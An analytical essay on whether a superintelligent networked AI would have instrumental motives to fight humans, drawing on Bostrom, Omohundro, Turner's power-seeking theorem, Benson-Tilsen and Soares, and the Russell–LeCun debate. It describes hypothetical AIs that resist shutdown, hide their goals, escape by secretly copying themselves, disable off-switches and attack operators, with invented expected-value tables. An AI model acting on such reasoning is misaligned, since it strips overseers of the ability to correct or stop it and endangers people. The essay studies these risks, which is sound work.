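# Would a Networked Superintelligence Fight Humans? Instrumental Motives for Physical Conflict

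## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. It would outdo the best mathematicians, engineers and negotiators at their own work, and nearly everyone else at theirs, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster can only play chess. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for well over a decade about whether such a system would turn on the people who built it. A familiar picture of this in popular culture comes from the Terminator films, in which a military network called Skynet sends machines to fight a war.

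The question is whether a superintelligence would have reason to fight humans, which is narrower than whether it would be dangerous. It might kill many people without fighting them. It might also want things that people do not want it to have, but never harm anyone to get them.

Nobody has built a networked superintelligence, so most work on the question consists of reasoning about which actions would best serve such an agent's goals. Experiments on present AI systems bear on the question only indirectly. A model that evades shutdown in a test may be copying a pattern from its training text rather than reasoning about the consequences, and a model that complies may lack the ability to do anything else.

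### The agent and its goals

A networked AI runs as software, often in many copies, on computers that share a network, and has no single body. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future system of roughly this kind. It has no physical form but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, though the slower physical world might limit them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares such AI to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet.

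Such an AI can move matter only through machines or people it can reach over the network. Destroying one machine would not end the AI, so switching it off means switching off every copy. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that software that can duplicate itself need not value any particular copy much, so long as something with the same goals carries on.

Saying that an AI "wants" an outcome means that it picks actions based on whether it predicts they will bring that outcome about. This requires no feelings, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI could pose a threat only if it were conscious.

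A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Someone who saves money to see the world wants the travel for itself and the money as a means. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which nobody has an urge to do, but which people with very different ambitions do because failing to would get in the way of nearly all of those ambitions. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (he calls this the orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence might care only about computing the decimals of pi. *Instrumental convergence* is the further thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI that manages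 a company's supply chain, which might gather resources and keep its options open because doing so helps it manage the supply chain well, without wanting to dominate anyone.

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or people at large intend. For example, developers who want fast deliveries to all their customers might build a scheduling AI whose goal is a low average delivery time, which it achieves by dropping remote addresses. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, uses the word in much the same sense. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds several incompatible meanings in use. Under one that is common among people who worry about takeover, a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Saklakov (2026) requires even less in *Formal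 Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, where an agent is misaligned if nothing in its reward penalizes harming or disempowering humans. An AI with an innocent goal can therefore be misaligned because of what the goal leaves out.

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. If an agent cares only about how many theorems it proves, and can choose between a certain 400 and a coin flip that yields 1,000 or none, it takes the coin flip, because that yields 500 on average. When researchers in this field call an AI rational, they usually mean that it chooses this way. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton treats rational and intelligent actors as maximizers of expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Saklakov likewise measures an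 AI's incentive to confront humans as the difference in expected reward between confronting them and remaining under their control. A real superintelligence might not fit this description exactly, but it is hard to say anything about what it would do without some such assumption.

### From a conflict of interest to a takeover

Discussions of AI and war often conflate conflict of interest, confrontation, violence, combat and takeover. One example is enough to show how they differ.

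Suppose an AI's final goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It resembles Bostrom's pi calculator, which would cooperate with people until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. The AI runs as several hundred copies in two data centers, and its operators plan to switch off every copy at the end of the month because they want the computers for something else.

The AI and its operators have a conflict of interest, meaning that they cannot both get all they want. This depends on the details of the AI's goal. If the goal were to prove as many theorems as possible before the operators call a halt, shutdown would not work against it. Bostrom's argument that an agent has an instrumental reason to stay around applies to goals that extend some way into the future. Nor does a conflict of interest have to lead to a hostile act. Researchers who count wars routinely distinguish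 the two. UCDP, Uppsala University's conflict data program, defines an "incompatibility" as a pair of stated positions that cannot both prevail, and counts it as an armed conflict only if the parties use arms and people die. The AI might have reason not to state its position. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* reports the argument that a system smarter than humans would have an incentive to hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere, in which case the operators would not know there was anything to negotiate about.

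A confrontation is an AI's attempt to take control from humans against their will, with or without violence. Saklakov's examples include disabling an off-switch, evading oversight and using force. The theorem-prover would try one of these only if it had some means of resisting and expected to prove more theorems by resisting than by choosing a peaceful option. The numbers below are invented, and a failed attempt yields no theorems.

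| What the AI does | Chance that it works | Theorems if it works | Expected theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the shutdown | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts an offer of spare computer time at night | 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Copies itself secretly to other computers | 40% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Attacks the operators physically | 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 |

If the operators offer nothing, the secret escape is worth trying at any chance of success above 1%, because accepting the shutdown yields only 100 theorems out of a possible 10,000. An AI that faces certain shutdown has very little to lose, which goes a long way to explain why shutdown takes up so much of this literature. The offer of computer time at night raises the bar from 1% to 30%. At the 40% in the table the AI still escapes; at 25% it would take the offer. (This treats the offer as certain. An AI that doubted whether the operators would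 keep their word would mark it down.)

Violence means physically harming people, which copying files does not do. In the table, the physical attack is more likely to succeed than the escape but is worth much less, because the fighting wrecks half the computers that the AI needs. So violence requires a further reason. Suppose that the operators withdraw their offer and become good at tracing copies, so that the escape works only one time in ten. The escape is now worth 1,000 theorems, and the attack, at 2,500, becomes the best choice. This happens because the alternatives have become worse, while the AI's goal and its indifference to the operators have stayed the same.

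It is not always clear what counts as violence. UCDP counts any material means as arms, including fire and water, so an AI that arranged for a dam to burst and flood a town would be using armed force even if it had no weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because stealing a password injures nobody but cutting the power to a hospital may kill patients.

Combat is sustained physical fighting in which both sides can hurt each other, so it is harder to reach than violence, which needs only one attacker. The attack on the operators turns into combat only if the humans survive it and can strike at something the AI needs, and both sides then keep fighting. There is violence but no combat if the police cut the power within the hour, or if the AI's first blow leaves nobody able to reply. UCDP again has separate categories. It records the deliberate killing of civilians by an organized armed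 group as one-sided violence, and reserves "battle-related deaths" for deaths from the use of armed force between warring parties. It requires 25 battle-related deaths in a year for an armed conflict and 1,000 for a war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sets no such numbers but similarly requires a conflict to be large-scale, violent and sustained, and fought to achieve a goal.

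A takeover is a successful confrontation after which AIs hold effectively all power. A theorem-prover that has escaped to rented servers abroad has won its confrontation but holds almost no power. To go further, it would need both the ability to take the rest and a reason to want it, perhaps that people would otherwise keep hunting down its copies. Combat is one possible means of takeover, but an AI could instead gain control of everything important by fraud and blackmail, and an AI that went to war could lose. Saklakov's model assumes that every confrontation succeeds permanently. This keeps the algebra simple but treats confrontation and takeover as one event, when the theorem-prover would have every reason to plan for them separately.

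Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that most writing on takeover argues that AI systems might seize vast power, then takes for granted that this would disempower humans. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, in which AIs exercise illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops. He concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AI power, and that the case for expecting AIs to gain so much is speculative. Conversely, people can lose control without any AI gaining power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that disruption alone can take this ability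 away. If faulty scheduling software wrecked a country's food supply, that would be a loss of control in their sense, but not a takeover.

### Four positions

With these distinctions in hand, the disagreement about whether a networked superintelligence would fight humans comes down to four positions.

1. The AI has no motive for conflict. Bales's own guess is that AI will not insatiably seek power, partly because he doubts steps in the argument that it would and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Bales quotes, has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous." *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a more specific doubt, that an AI might reach its final goal better by some specialized means than by gathering general power, though it finds the case for a takeover motive strong enough to take seriously.

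2. The AI has a motive but would settle peacefully. Goldstein starts from the observation that most conflicts do not end in war, because war uses up resources that the two sides could have divided between them. Clifton puts it as a puzzle: why would intelligent, rational actors behave in a way that leaves all of them worse off than they could be? The theorem-prover that accepts computer time at night belongs here.

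3. The AI would use violence but never need combat. This is the natural view for anyone who expects the gap in power to be enormous. Goldstein remarks that strategic models of conflict have no application to humans who step on ant-hills, since the costs of conflict fall away as the disparity grows.

4. The AI would fight. Goldstein argues that war is relatively likely between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours, because each side would find it hard to judge the other's strength and hard to trust any deal.

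Goldstein appears under three of the four positions without contradicting himself. He thinks that conflicting parties usually have reason to settle, but that some of the usual conditions for settlement would be missing between humans and AIs, and he limits that argument to AIs whose power is in the same range as ours. A superintelligence exceeds humans in ability by definition, but not necessarily in power. A newly built one might control a few thousand computers and no machines that can lift anything, which would make it weaker than a small state in every physical respect. If its power grew, it could become roughly equal to humans before becoming overwhelmingly stronger, and a different position could be right at each stage.

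## Is war with machines only a story?

A quick way to dismiss the idea of war between humans and AI is to point out where most people first met it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The picture of a war with machines comes from fiction, above all from the Terminator films.
2. Writers choose plots that will hold an audience. They want evenly matched sides, enemies the camera can see and heroes with a chance of winning, whether or not a real AI would fight that way.
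3. The picture is therefore no evidence about what a real AI would do.

I think this is mostly right, but it proves less than the people who use it tend to suppose.

### Skynet

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a computer network that runs American nuclear defenses. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the second film, Skynet goes online in August 1997, learns fast and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by firing missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. The survivors fight its robots for decades and win in 2029. In the third film, Skynet is a networked AI running on thousands of servers, with no core for the heroes to destroy.

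Stories about machines fighting humans go back at least to 1920, when Karel Čapek wrote the play that introduced the word "robot". In it, a robot uprising ends mankind. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list, from memory, the key decisions that AIs and robots make in 824 works, most of them science fiction. On the questions for which people had labeled the acceptable answers, the fictional machines chose acceptably only 21.2% of the time. Current models, given the same dilemmas in writing, did so 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% with a list of rules to follow. Written answers are weak evidence of how a model would act, and a list of works in which a machine faces a memorable choice leaves out machines that never face one. Still, premise 2 would predict the low figure for fiction. The model that listed the decisions also got Skynet's motive wrong,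 though it had presumably been trained on a lot of text about Skynet. It described a strike meant to preserve life on the planet, but in the films Skynet was protecting itself.

On premise 1, *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that fiction fundamentally shapes what people expect of AI, and that people overestimate the danger of an armed, autonomous AI wiping out humanity. Some people do seem to base their arguments on films. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of steps, attributes to four speakers a chain in which AI systems become autonomous or escape control, then turn hostile like Skynet or Frankenstein. As summarized there, the chain uses the comparison to fiction in place of a step explaining why the systems would turn hostile.

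The premise fits researchers less well. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares* that he was never into the Terminator films and grew up with little television. (He did read science fiction, and counts a Vernor Vinge novel among his favorite books, so this is a small point.)

### Why stories make poor forecasts

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called this selection effect the "good-story bias." Few films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning and with no successor. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. People who get their sense of the future from films will therefore overestimate how realistic the robot army is and underestimate how realistic sudden extinction is.

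The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took this further in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He argues that correcting for known distortions would not be enough to turn a story into a forecast, because a story cannot express uncertainty. He parodies a novel that tries, in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus with 45%. A real novelist has to pick one weapon, and then one outcome for every later scene.

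All this detail makes the story vivid but also improbable. Suppose that a superintelligence has an even chance of resisting shutdown and, if it resists, an even chance of striking first. Suppose too that each remaining part of the film has an even chance, given the parts before it: many people survive the strike, they can still hurt the AI, it fights them with robot soldiers, and the war lasts for decades. The chance of the whole film is then one in 64, or about 1.6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who rightly rejects the film should still worry. The chance that the AI resists shutdown and strikes first is one in four.

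Yudkowsky also objects to starting the discussion from fiction. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, and he treats a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, one of 2 to the power of 100 possibilities. Most of the work is in narrowing these to a few worth discussing, and someone who opens by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped 98 of the 100 halvings. The discussion then turns to who would win, and nobody asks how many kinds of mind an AI might have, or how much depends on the way people build it. He also notices that viewers who know a film is invented still ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if it were a historical case.

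Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and he did not mean any of this to be reassuring. Instead of marching robot armies, he describes a superintelligence that uses advanced technology to win at once.

### Singer's four conditions

Another way to test the film is to treat it as a forecast and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. The strategist P. W. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, listed four conditions for a takeover by something like Skynet:

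1. The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
2. They are more intelligent than humans but lack good human qualities such as empathy and ethics.
3. They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
4. Humans have no working fail-safe, and no other way to override the machines or shape what they do.

Singer gave reasons to doubt each of them. Armies bought robots so that they would lose machines instead of soldiers, and a survival instinct would defeat that purpose. His robot vacuum cleaner could not work out how to get out from under his sofa. The Global Hawk drone could fly 3,000 miles, search for a target for 24 hours and land by itself, but it depended on people on the ground to fuel it, repair it and update its instructions.

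The vacuum cleaner is now a badly dated example, but the second condition still seems unmet because nobody has built a superintelligence. The third is the most clearly unmet, since data centers depend on people at every stage. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make its chips would destroy the system that sustains it. The fourth also seems unmet, because operators can still shut down the systems they run. Of the four, however, this is the condition that a networked AI would affect most, since an off-switch works only on the copies that somebody knows about. The first condition is harder to judge, because some models have evaded shutdown in tests and an AI with survival as an instrumental goal would not need an instinct.

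Two or three unmet conditions may not be much reassurance. Singer himself raises the objection that a superintelligent machine would find a way around each barrier, and notes that Skynet manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs. An AI that can pay or blackmail mechanics does not need robots that repair themselves. The conditions also describe a complete takeover by machines, and violence requires much less. For example, the theorem-proving AI described earlier could attack its operators without meeting the third condition.

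A more recent list has the same weakness. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, lists four things his team thought an AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these abilities would fail, but also that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The team made human help a requirement, whereas Singer treated it as a way around his barriers.

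Both lists include independence from human labor, but an AI might not need this until the end. According to a comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry and could keep people working in the power stations until machines could replace them. So the third condition limits when an AI could do without people much more than it limits when an AI could start giving them orders.

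Singer ends by preferring *The Matrix* as a guide, but only as a metaphor for how deeply people already depend on technology that few understand. He asks why machines would need to plot a takeover when we can do nothing important without them.

### How much the argument proves

The existence of films about a war with machines is not evidence about whether one will happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of such a war. Studios like these plots, so suppose also that they are 95% likely to make Terminator films whether or not the war is coming. The films' existence then leaves the estimate at 10%. If watching them had raised this person's estimate to 30%, the fictional-evidence argument is a reason to go back to 10%, but not to go to zero. Going to zero would take a separate argument about what AIs would want, such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador's claim, in Scientific American's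 *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that AI has no drive to dominate.

A belief also isn't false just because it began in fiction. H. G. Wells wrote about an "atomic bomb" about three decades before anyone built one. His novel wasn't evidence that such a bomb was possible, but a reader who dismissed the idea because it came from a novel would have been wrong. Similarly, two well-known disaster films are about asteroid impacts, but astronomers have good reasons to track asteroids that don't depend on the films.

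The Wells case also shows that premise 2 is slightly too strong, because fiction can affect what people build. Singer reports that Wells's story helped guide the thinkers behind the Manhattan Project, and that the American military once asked a robotics firm whether it could design a robot like the "Hunter-Killer" of the Terminator films. This influence is a reason to expect armed robots that serve human armies, but it does little to show that an AI would turn them on people.

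Bostrom argues that someone who corrects for the good-story bias should lower their confidence in dramatic catastrophes and raise it in boring ones, which may increase their estimate of the total risk. For example, a person who gave 8% to a robot war and 2% to a sudden, silent extinction might change those estimates to 3% and 8%. Their estimate for war would fall, but their total would rise from 10% to 11%. More optimistic people who cite the bias leave out this possibility.

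### What survives of the film

*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI should accept the comparison with *The Terminator*, which many of them dislike. skluug, who claims no expertise, argues that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. This possibility makes rogue AI both a plausible film plot and a real concern. skluug suspects that people mostly deny the resemblance because the film sounds silly and they do not want to sound silly too.

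In the *Terminator* films, Skynet attacks people because it regards them as a threat, and in the second film because they are trying to switch it off. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, likewise turns on the crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. I think skluug is right that Skynet doesn't fit the usual complaint that robots in films hate humanity. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom skluug quotes, mocked stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity." That complaint fits *The Matrix* better, where a machine gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

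Skynet's resistance to shutdown appears almost unchanged in the serious literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the standard argument about rogue AI. In this argument, people fail to specify what they want, notice that the AI is doing something else, and try to correct it or turn it off. The AI resists to protect both itself and its goal. If it is superintelligent by then, it can anticipate and counter what people try. The argument doesn't require the AI to hate people or use robot soldiers. In Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares the AI to builders who have nothing against ants but put a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be.

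The realistic case also includes a pre-emptive strike, but it comes earlier than Skynet's. Skynet waits until its operators try to shut it down, whereas an AI that hid its objective until people could no longer interfere would act before anyone saw a reason to try.

A war with machines need not involve humanoid soldiers, since an AI can use any machine or person it can reach. Armed force is harder to rule out. skluug cites a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. A Vox article took "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano replied that he meant influence over resources in general, and that control of the military was a central example.

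The long, evenly matched war takes up most of the films' screen time and has the least support. The films call Skynet a new order of intelligence, but it never does anything especially clever, and it loses to guerrillas. skluug concedes this and attributes it to the plot, since there would be no film if humans stood no chance. On that view, the real risk is "worse than Terminator." Goldstein is a partial exception among serious writers because he thinks war is relatively likely, but with AIs of roughly human-level power. A Skynet that could lose to guerrillas would be closer to those AIs than to a superintelligence too powerful for humans to oppose.

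## Self-preservation and resources as motives

Researchers who expect an AI to resist shutdown start with an AI that has some ordinary goal and work out what would help it reach that goal. They don't assume that the AI is self-aware or has a survival instinct. In the *Terminator* films, by contrast, Skynet wants to survive, seemingly because it has become self-aware.

Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful. He thought that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share a number of "drives," tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom developed this claim into the instrumental convergence thesis. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists five shared instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and resources. Of these, survival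 and resources could most directly set an AI against people, each in a different way.

### Two motives

The argument about survival has two premises about the AI and one about people.

1. The AI picks actions by predicting how far each would advance its final goal.
2. For most final goals, the AI would predict more success if it kept running than if it stopped.
3. It therefore has an instrumental reason to keep running.
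4. People are able to switch it off, and they might.
5. It therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent them.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will predict that the world would contain fewer paperclips without it, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. The premise fails for some goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to kill itself. A more practical exception is an AI with a short task, which has no reason to survive once it has finished.

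A networked AI has less reason to value any one of its copies, but this does not remove the motive for self-preservation. According to Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), each copy would usually still want to survive, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies'. The copies would also have reason to spread out for better protection.

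The argument about resources starts from the same premise.

1. The AI picks actions by predicting how far each would advance its final goal.
2. For most final goals, the AI would predict more success with more resources.
3. It therefore has an instrumental reason to acquire resources.
4. People own, use and live among resources that it could use.
5. It therefore has an instrumental reason to take them, unless taking them would cost more than they are worth to it.

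LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy as resources an AI could turn into more hardware, backups and protection. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as proving a single theorem, might want some of these. It could use a second data center to check the proof, and a third to check the second's work. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recalls two more extreme examples. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Soares had earlier imagined an AI that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people as test subjects.

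The survival motive comes from a threat, so it weakens if people lose the ability to switch the AI off, or if they convince it that they never will. The resource motive comes from what people have. No promise from them would remove it, though another supply might reduce it. Bostrom's 2014 book mentions both motives in discussing an AI that calculates the decimals of pi. In the passage Gallow quotes, Bostrom writes that humans "might" be potential threats to such an AI but are "certainly" physical resources.

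Some people object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that someone playing a much stronger chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict who will win. Similarly, we might be unable to guess an AI's plans and still expect it to end up running and with plenty of resources. This is a fair reply about the outcome, but war is only one way to reach that outcome, so it is harder to predict, like a move in the chess game.

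### The power-seeking theorem

Both arguments rely on the vague phrase "most final goals." *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made it precise using a Markov decision process. This model specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent values being there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. Shutdown is a terminal state, which no action can leave.

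Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and that if it stays on it can reach any one of three other end states and remain there. We don't know its goal, so we draw the rewards for the four end states independently from a single continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four and staying on is best three times in four. If the agent could reach a thousand other end states instead of three, shutdown would be best one time in 1,001. Even without a survival instinct, the agent stays on because it can reach most of the end states it might prefer only if it does.

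Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. If the rewards in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in shutdown gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can still choose among A, B and C gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so staying on counts as seeking power.

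Their theorem does not require independent draws. It applies to any set of rewards and compares the different ways of assigning them to states. If the rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. In general, the assignments that favor one given end state never outnumber those that favor the rest. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Moving left into a ghost leads only to the "game over" state, whereas other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

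The result has several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues state themselves. It counts every shuffling of goals equally, but developers usually try to specify a good goal. If a developer managed to give shutdown on command the highest reward, the agent would accept it. Turner and colleagues reply that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify. The theorem also concerns optimal policies in finite, fully visible worlds, and real AI systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated.

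How often shutdown is the best option also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. The main result is for a discount factor of 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. At a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the two possible next states, shutdown and the junction from which it could reach A, B and C. If the rewards for both states come from the same distribution, shutdown is best half the time.

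The most important limit for the question of war is that nobody resists in the small case, so the agent loses nothing by staying on and has nobody to fight. If staying on instead reduced its reward by 0.25, with rewards again spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on would be best about half the time rather than three-quarters. With a reduction of 0.5, it would be best about 27% of the time. The theorem covers which end states an agent would prefer, but not what it would lose in overcoming people who object.

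Counting end states can even suggest that war is unlikely to be the best option. Suppose that C is the state in which the AI has fought its operators and won. C is then best only one time in four, just as shutdown is. Victory could, however, open up many further possibilities. If it gave access to nine end states that no peaceful path could reach, and A, B and shutdown were the only others, a certain victory without losses would be best nine times in 12. The result therefore depends on what fighting would make possible, which the theorem takes as given. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they also write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

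### Taking resources from other people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to asking whether an AI would take what people have. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent can spend its resources on actions in any region, and some actions produce more resources than they use. Its score is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. One region contains people, and the agent may be indifferent to what happens there.

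The paper's central idea is a "cheap lunch," a series of actions in a region that may need resources at first but uses none up permanently and produces something new. Its example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later replace. The paper proves three theorems about regions that offer a cheap lunch.

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch uses only resources that some best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
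2. If those resources would also let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region.

The "Bit Universe" model illustrates this. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. Switching a 0 to a 1 uses one unit of energy. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

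Suppose the agent cares only about its own region, which has four 0s, and values each 1 there at one point. People live in another region of four cells, arranged the way they like them. If the agent leaves the people's cells alone, it has to burn two of its own to switch the other two, and it ends with two points. If it burns all four of theirs, it can switch all four of its own and end with four points. It therefore burns their cells, even though it does not dislike the people. If it also valued their arrangement at one point, it would still burn their cells, because leaving them alone would give it only three points. If it valued the arrangement at three points, it would leave their cells alone.

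An agent that cares about a region may not be much better for the people in it than one that doesn't. If this agent also wanted 1s in the people's region, it would rewrite their cells as 1s wherever it could and burn the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent in this toy world changes the people's region whatever it values.

The theorems do not show that the agent would fight for the region. By definition, a cheap lunch involves no permanent loss of resources, and a war that destroys power stations and data centers causes a large one. In the example, an agent that permanently used up five units of energy to seize four would do worse than if it had left the people alone. The people in the model do not defend themselves unless someone writes their resistance into the rules of their region, and it is then an open question whether a cheap lunch remains. The model does support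 the claim that the agent will trade with people only while trade yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade could well be the better choice for a machine that is not much more powerful than the whole human race.

An agent that can use resources both on Earth and in space has no reason to stop at one supply. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite, claims that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that computers may be easier to cool in space and that the asteroid belt may be a better place for solar panels. But Tipler would be right only if taking the Earth's resources used up more than it gained, and the Earth is rich in energy. Each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square meter holds 100 million joules in living matter, or about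 ten days' worth of sunlight.

This seems right as far as it goes. The abundance of the asteroid belt is not by itself a reason to spare the Earth. But when Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the cost would be low, they point to how readily humans have gained a surplus from the biosphere, and humans did not have to take most of it from anything that could shoot back. Against armed owners, a distant supply might be the cheaper one to use first. For a superintelligence that had nothing to fear from the owners, distance would count for more than their resistance, and Tipler's argument would lose most of its force. (A newly built AI might be in neither position, since it would have no rockets and would need people's permission or their mistakes to get any.)

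### The coffee robot

The best-known objection to these arguments is that they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised it in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. Humans associate the two, they argued, because our ancestors were violent primates who used intelligence to gain rank. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals but live largely solitary lives, and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

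Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered them in a public online exchange that year with a small decision problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Although the robot has no hatred or survival instinct, its best policy is to press the button, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

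To illustrate his proof, suppose the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. The robot then succeeds 99% of the time if it leaves the button alone and 100% of the time if it presses it. It presses the button for that one-point gain because its reward doesn't penalize doing so. Zador replied that a real robot would run a risk, since people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carried a 2% chance that somebody would stop the robot, pressing it would succeed only 98% of the time, so the robot would leave the person alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off-switch instead of killing anyone.

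Russell answered that his claim applied only to the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Both seem to be right. Russell showed that a motive to resist can arise without any drive to dominate, which refutes the argument about natural selection. The orangutan example does little to support that argument, since an orangutan that never fights for rank still looks for food and avoids predators. Zador, however, was asking whether the robot would kill, and he was right that this depends on the risks and the alternatives, such as the force field, which involves confrontation but no violence.

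LeCun also replied that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and he thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. If a safeguard failed, he said, people could change the goal or build a second AI whose only job was to stop the first. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell thought the example supported his own side, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

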